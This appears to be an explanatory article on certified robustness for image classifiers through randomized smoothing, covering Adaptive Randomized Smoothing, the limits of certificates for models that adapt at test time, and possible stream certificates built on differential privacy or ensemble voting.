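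$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_+})-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_-})\Big).$$

The length is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all color values.

For a tissue patch with pixel values from 0 to 1, suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the model calls at least 90% of noisy copies tumor and at most 10% healthy. The radius is then $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. A patch of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 color values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers changes of up to $0.64/\sqrt{27{,}648}\approx0.0039$ per value, or about one of 255 brightness levels. If the attacker changes only one value, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.64.

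The proof works because noise makes two similar images hard to tell apart. If the original image produces "tumor" with probability $p$, then any image at distance $d$ from it produces "tumor" with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big).$$

With $p=0.9$, the bound is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where the other class could take over. The bound holds for any classifier, however complicated, so the method works for large networks.

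In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. For each image in their CIFAR-10 tests, Lyu and colleagues used 50,000 noisy copies to estimate the probability of the winning class, and allowed a 5% chance that the certificate was wrong.

### Why the proof doesn't cover a stream

The proof behind a certificate compares a fixed function's outputs on two versions of one input. One can freeze a copy of an adapted model and correctly certify its next prediction. But the certificate covers only changes to the current input, because the proof assumes fixed weights, even if malicious inputs helped produce them.

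Suppose that, after adapting to the honest stream, the tissue model would have classified 90% of noisy copies of a patch as tumor and certified that prediction. Malicious inputs earlier in the day have changed its weights, and it now classifies only 40% of them as tumor. It predicts "healthy" and certifies that answer with a radius of $0.5\times0.25\approx0.13$. Each certificate is valid for its own model, but an operator who sees only the second has no sign that an attack changed the diagnosis.

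Batch statistics cause a similar problem. If normalization uses the other patches in the batch, the certificate assumes that those patches stay the same.

Adaptation without memory can be compatible with smoothing. If a method starts from the source model, adapts to a single noisy copy of the image and then classifies that copy, the whole procedure is a fixed function of the noisy copy, so the standard proof applies. But the method would have to repeat the adaptation for each of thousands of copies. It also couldn't use the original image while adapting, because an attacker could then influence the model through an input with no noise added.

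### Charging for two looks

Lyu and colleagues developed Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS) to let a model process an input more than once. They borrow a rule from differential privacy, which limits how much a randomized output can reveal about the data behind it. Similarly, a smoothed prediction should reveal little about whether an attacker has slightly changed the image.

If step $i$ adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, each step may use the results of earlier ones, and the certified radius is

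$$r=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_+})-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_-})\Big).$$

Each additional look therefore lowers the effective noise unless the looks are made noisier. Two equal looks match one look at $\sigma=0.5$ if each has noise of $\sqrt2\times0.5\approx0.71$. Then $1/0.71^2=2$ for each look, the sum is 4, and the effective noise is $1/\sqrt4=0.5$. With the same probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is again 0.64. Two looks at $\sigma=0.5$ would have an effective noise of only 0.35, and the radius would fall to 0.45.

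This is the same noise level as averaging two independent noisy images would give, so making the second noisy image depend on the first requires no extra noise. ARS uses the first noisy image to predict a mask, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 according to how useful it looks. It then multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise to produce the second. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

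The mask helps against an attacker who can change every pixel by a small amount. Hiding part of the image hides the attacker's changes there, so the second look needs less noise for the same protection. If only one ninth of the pixels matter and the mask keeps exactly those, the noise in the second look can fall from 0.71 to 0.24, a third of its usual level. Averaging with the first look brings the noise on the useful pixels to 0.22, compared with 0.5 in ordinary smoothing. This advantage disappears if the certificate covers any change up to a given total length, because an attacker could concentrate the whole change on the pixels that the mask keeps.

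To test this, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images on larger, irrelevant backgrounds. They also used CelebA, a set of face photographs, where the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open. Random cropping varied the mouth's position. The table gives percent accuracy on unaltered images. "Best alternative" is the strongest other method they tested, excluding standard smoothing.

| Test | Noise $\sigma$ | Standard smoothing | Best alternative | ARS |
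|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 0.5 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 96 by 96 background | 0.5 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 96 by 96 background | 1.0 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 56.3 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 91.0 | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| CelebA | 1.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57.2 | Not tested | 57.4 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 43.6 | Not tested | 44.5 |

The large gains come from tasks the researchers designed to have many irrelevant pixels. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a mask fixed during training did slightly better than ARS at this noise level. The CIFAR-10 results use only 200 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. On ImageNet, ARS gained less than a point at these noise levels, and at $\sigma=0.25$ its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.7%.

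Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It improved more on CelebA, rising from 45.0% to 79.3% at $\sigma=0.5$ for a change of 0.004 per pixel value, or about one brightness level. On ImageNet at the same noise level, it rose from 48.9% to 50.5% for a change of 0.001. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds with ARS and 12 seconds with standard smoothing.

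ARS adapts to each input separately. The weights of the mask model and the classifier stay fixed after training, and the mask for one image has no effect on the next. This makes the proof possible, but it also means that ARS can't learn a hospital's new stain from a stream of slides, as Tent or CoTTA can. Lyu and colleagues leave methods that optimize a model at test time to future work.

### What a stream certificate would have to bound

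A certificate for a model with memory would have to bound how far malicious inputs can change the weights and statistics, and how far those changes can alter a later prediction. The difficult part is bounding how the updates in between shrink or amplify the changes. DUA's running average gives old inputs less and less weight, so the effect of an attack shrinks. Entropy minimization can instead reinforce a slight bias toward one class. If each of 1,000 updates enlarged an early disturbance by 1%, the disturbance would grow by a factor of about 21,000, and a bound that multiplied these factors would be useless.

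Lyu and colleagues suggest a way to bound the effect of a disturbance without tracking how it grows. Their approach is based on DP-SGD, a private training method that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to every update. Further processing of a noisy result can't make two possible streams easier to tell apart, so the privacy guarantee also covers all later updates.

Their composition rule implies what such a certificate could look like. Suppose replacing one input can move an update by at most $s$, each update includes noise with standard deviation $\nu$, and an attacker replaces at most one input in each of $k$ batches. The attacker also changes the current input by a distance $d$, and the prediction on it uses noise $\sigma$. The answer can't change as long as

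$$k\,\frac{s^2}{\nu^2}+\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\;<\;\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_+})-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_-})}{2}\right)^2.$$

With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the right side is 1.64. If $s/\nu=0.1$, the certificate covers 164 malicious inputs when the current input is unaltered, and 128 when the attacker also changes the current patch by 0.3 with $\sigma=0.5$. Malicious inputs in the same batch do more harm because their effects on one update add up before squaring. If they were all in one batch and the current input were unaltered, the certificate would cover only 12.

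These numbers depend on demanding conditions. The 90% has to be a probability over all the noise, including the noise in every past update, so the operator would have to adapt many copies of the model to the same stream and take a vote among them. The operator would also have to remove batch normalization, or at least fix its statistics, because a malicious input could otherwise change the gradients of every other input in its batch. The noise would slow useful adaptation, perhaps enough to cancel its benefit.

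A vote among separate copies of the model gives a cruder guarantee without adding noise. Suppose a service permanently assigns each user to one of 25 copies, and each copy adapts only to its own users' inputs. All 25 vote on a new patch before any of them adapts to it, and 20 vote "tumor". An attacker who controls accounts on seven copies can change at most seven votes, which leaves a majority of 13 to 12. The result holds for any adaptation method and any number of malicious inputs from those accounts, provided that the patch is unaltered. However, the service would need 25 times the storage, and each copy would learn from only about a twenty-fifth of the stream. The vote would also protect a wrong diagnosis if honest inputs had led most of the copies to it.
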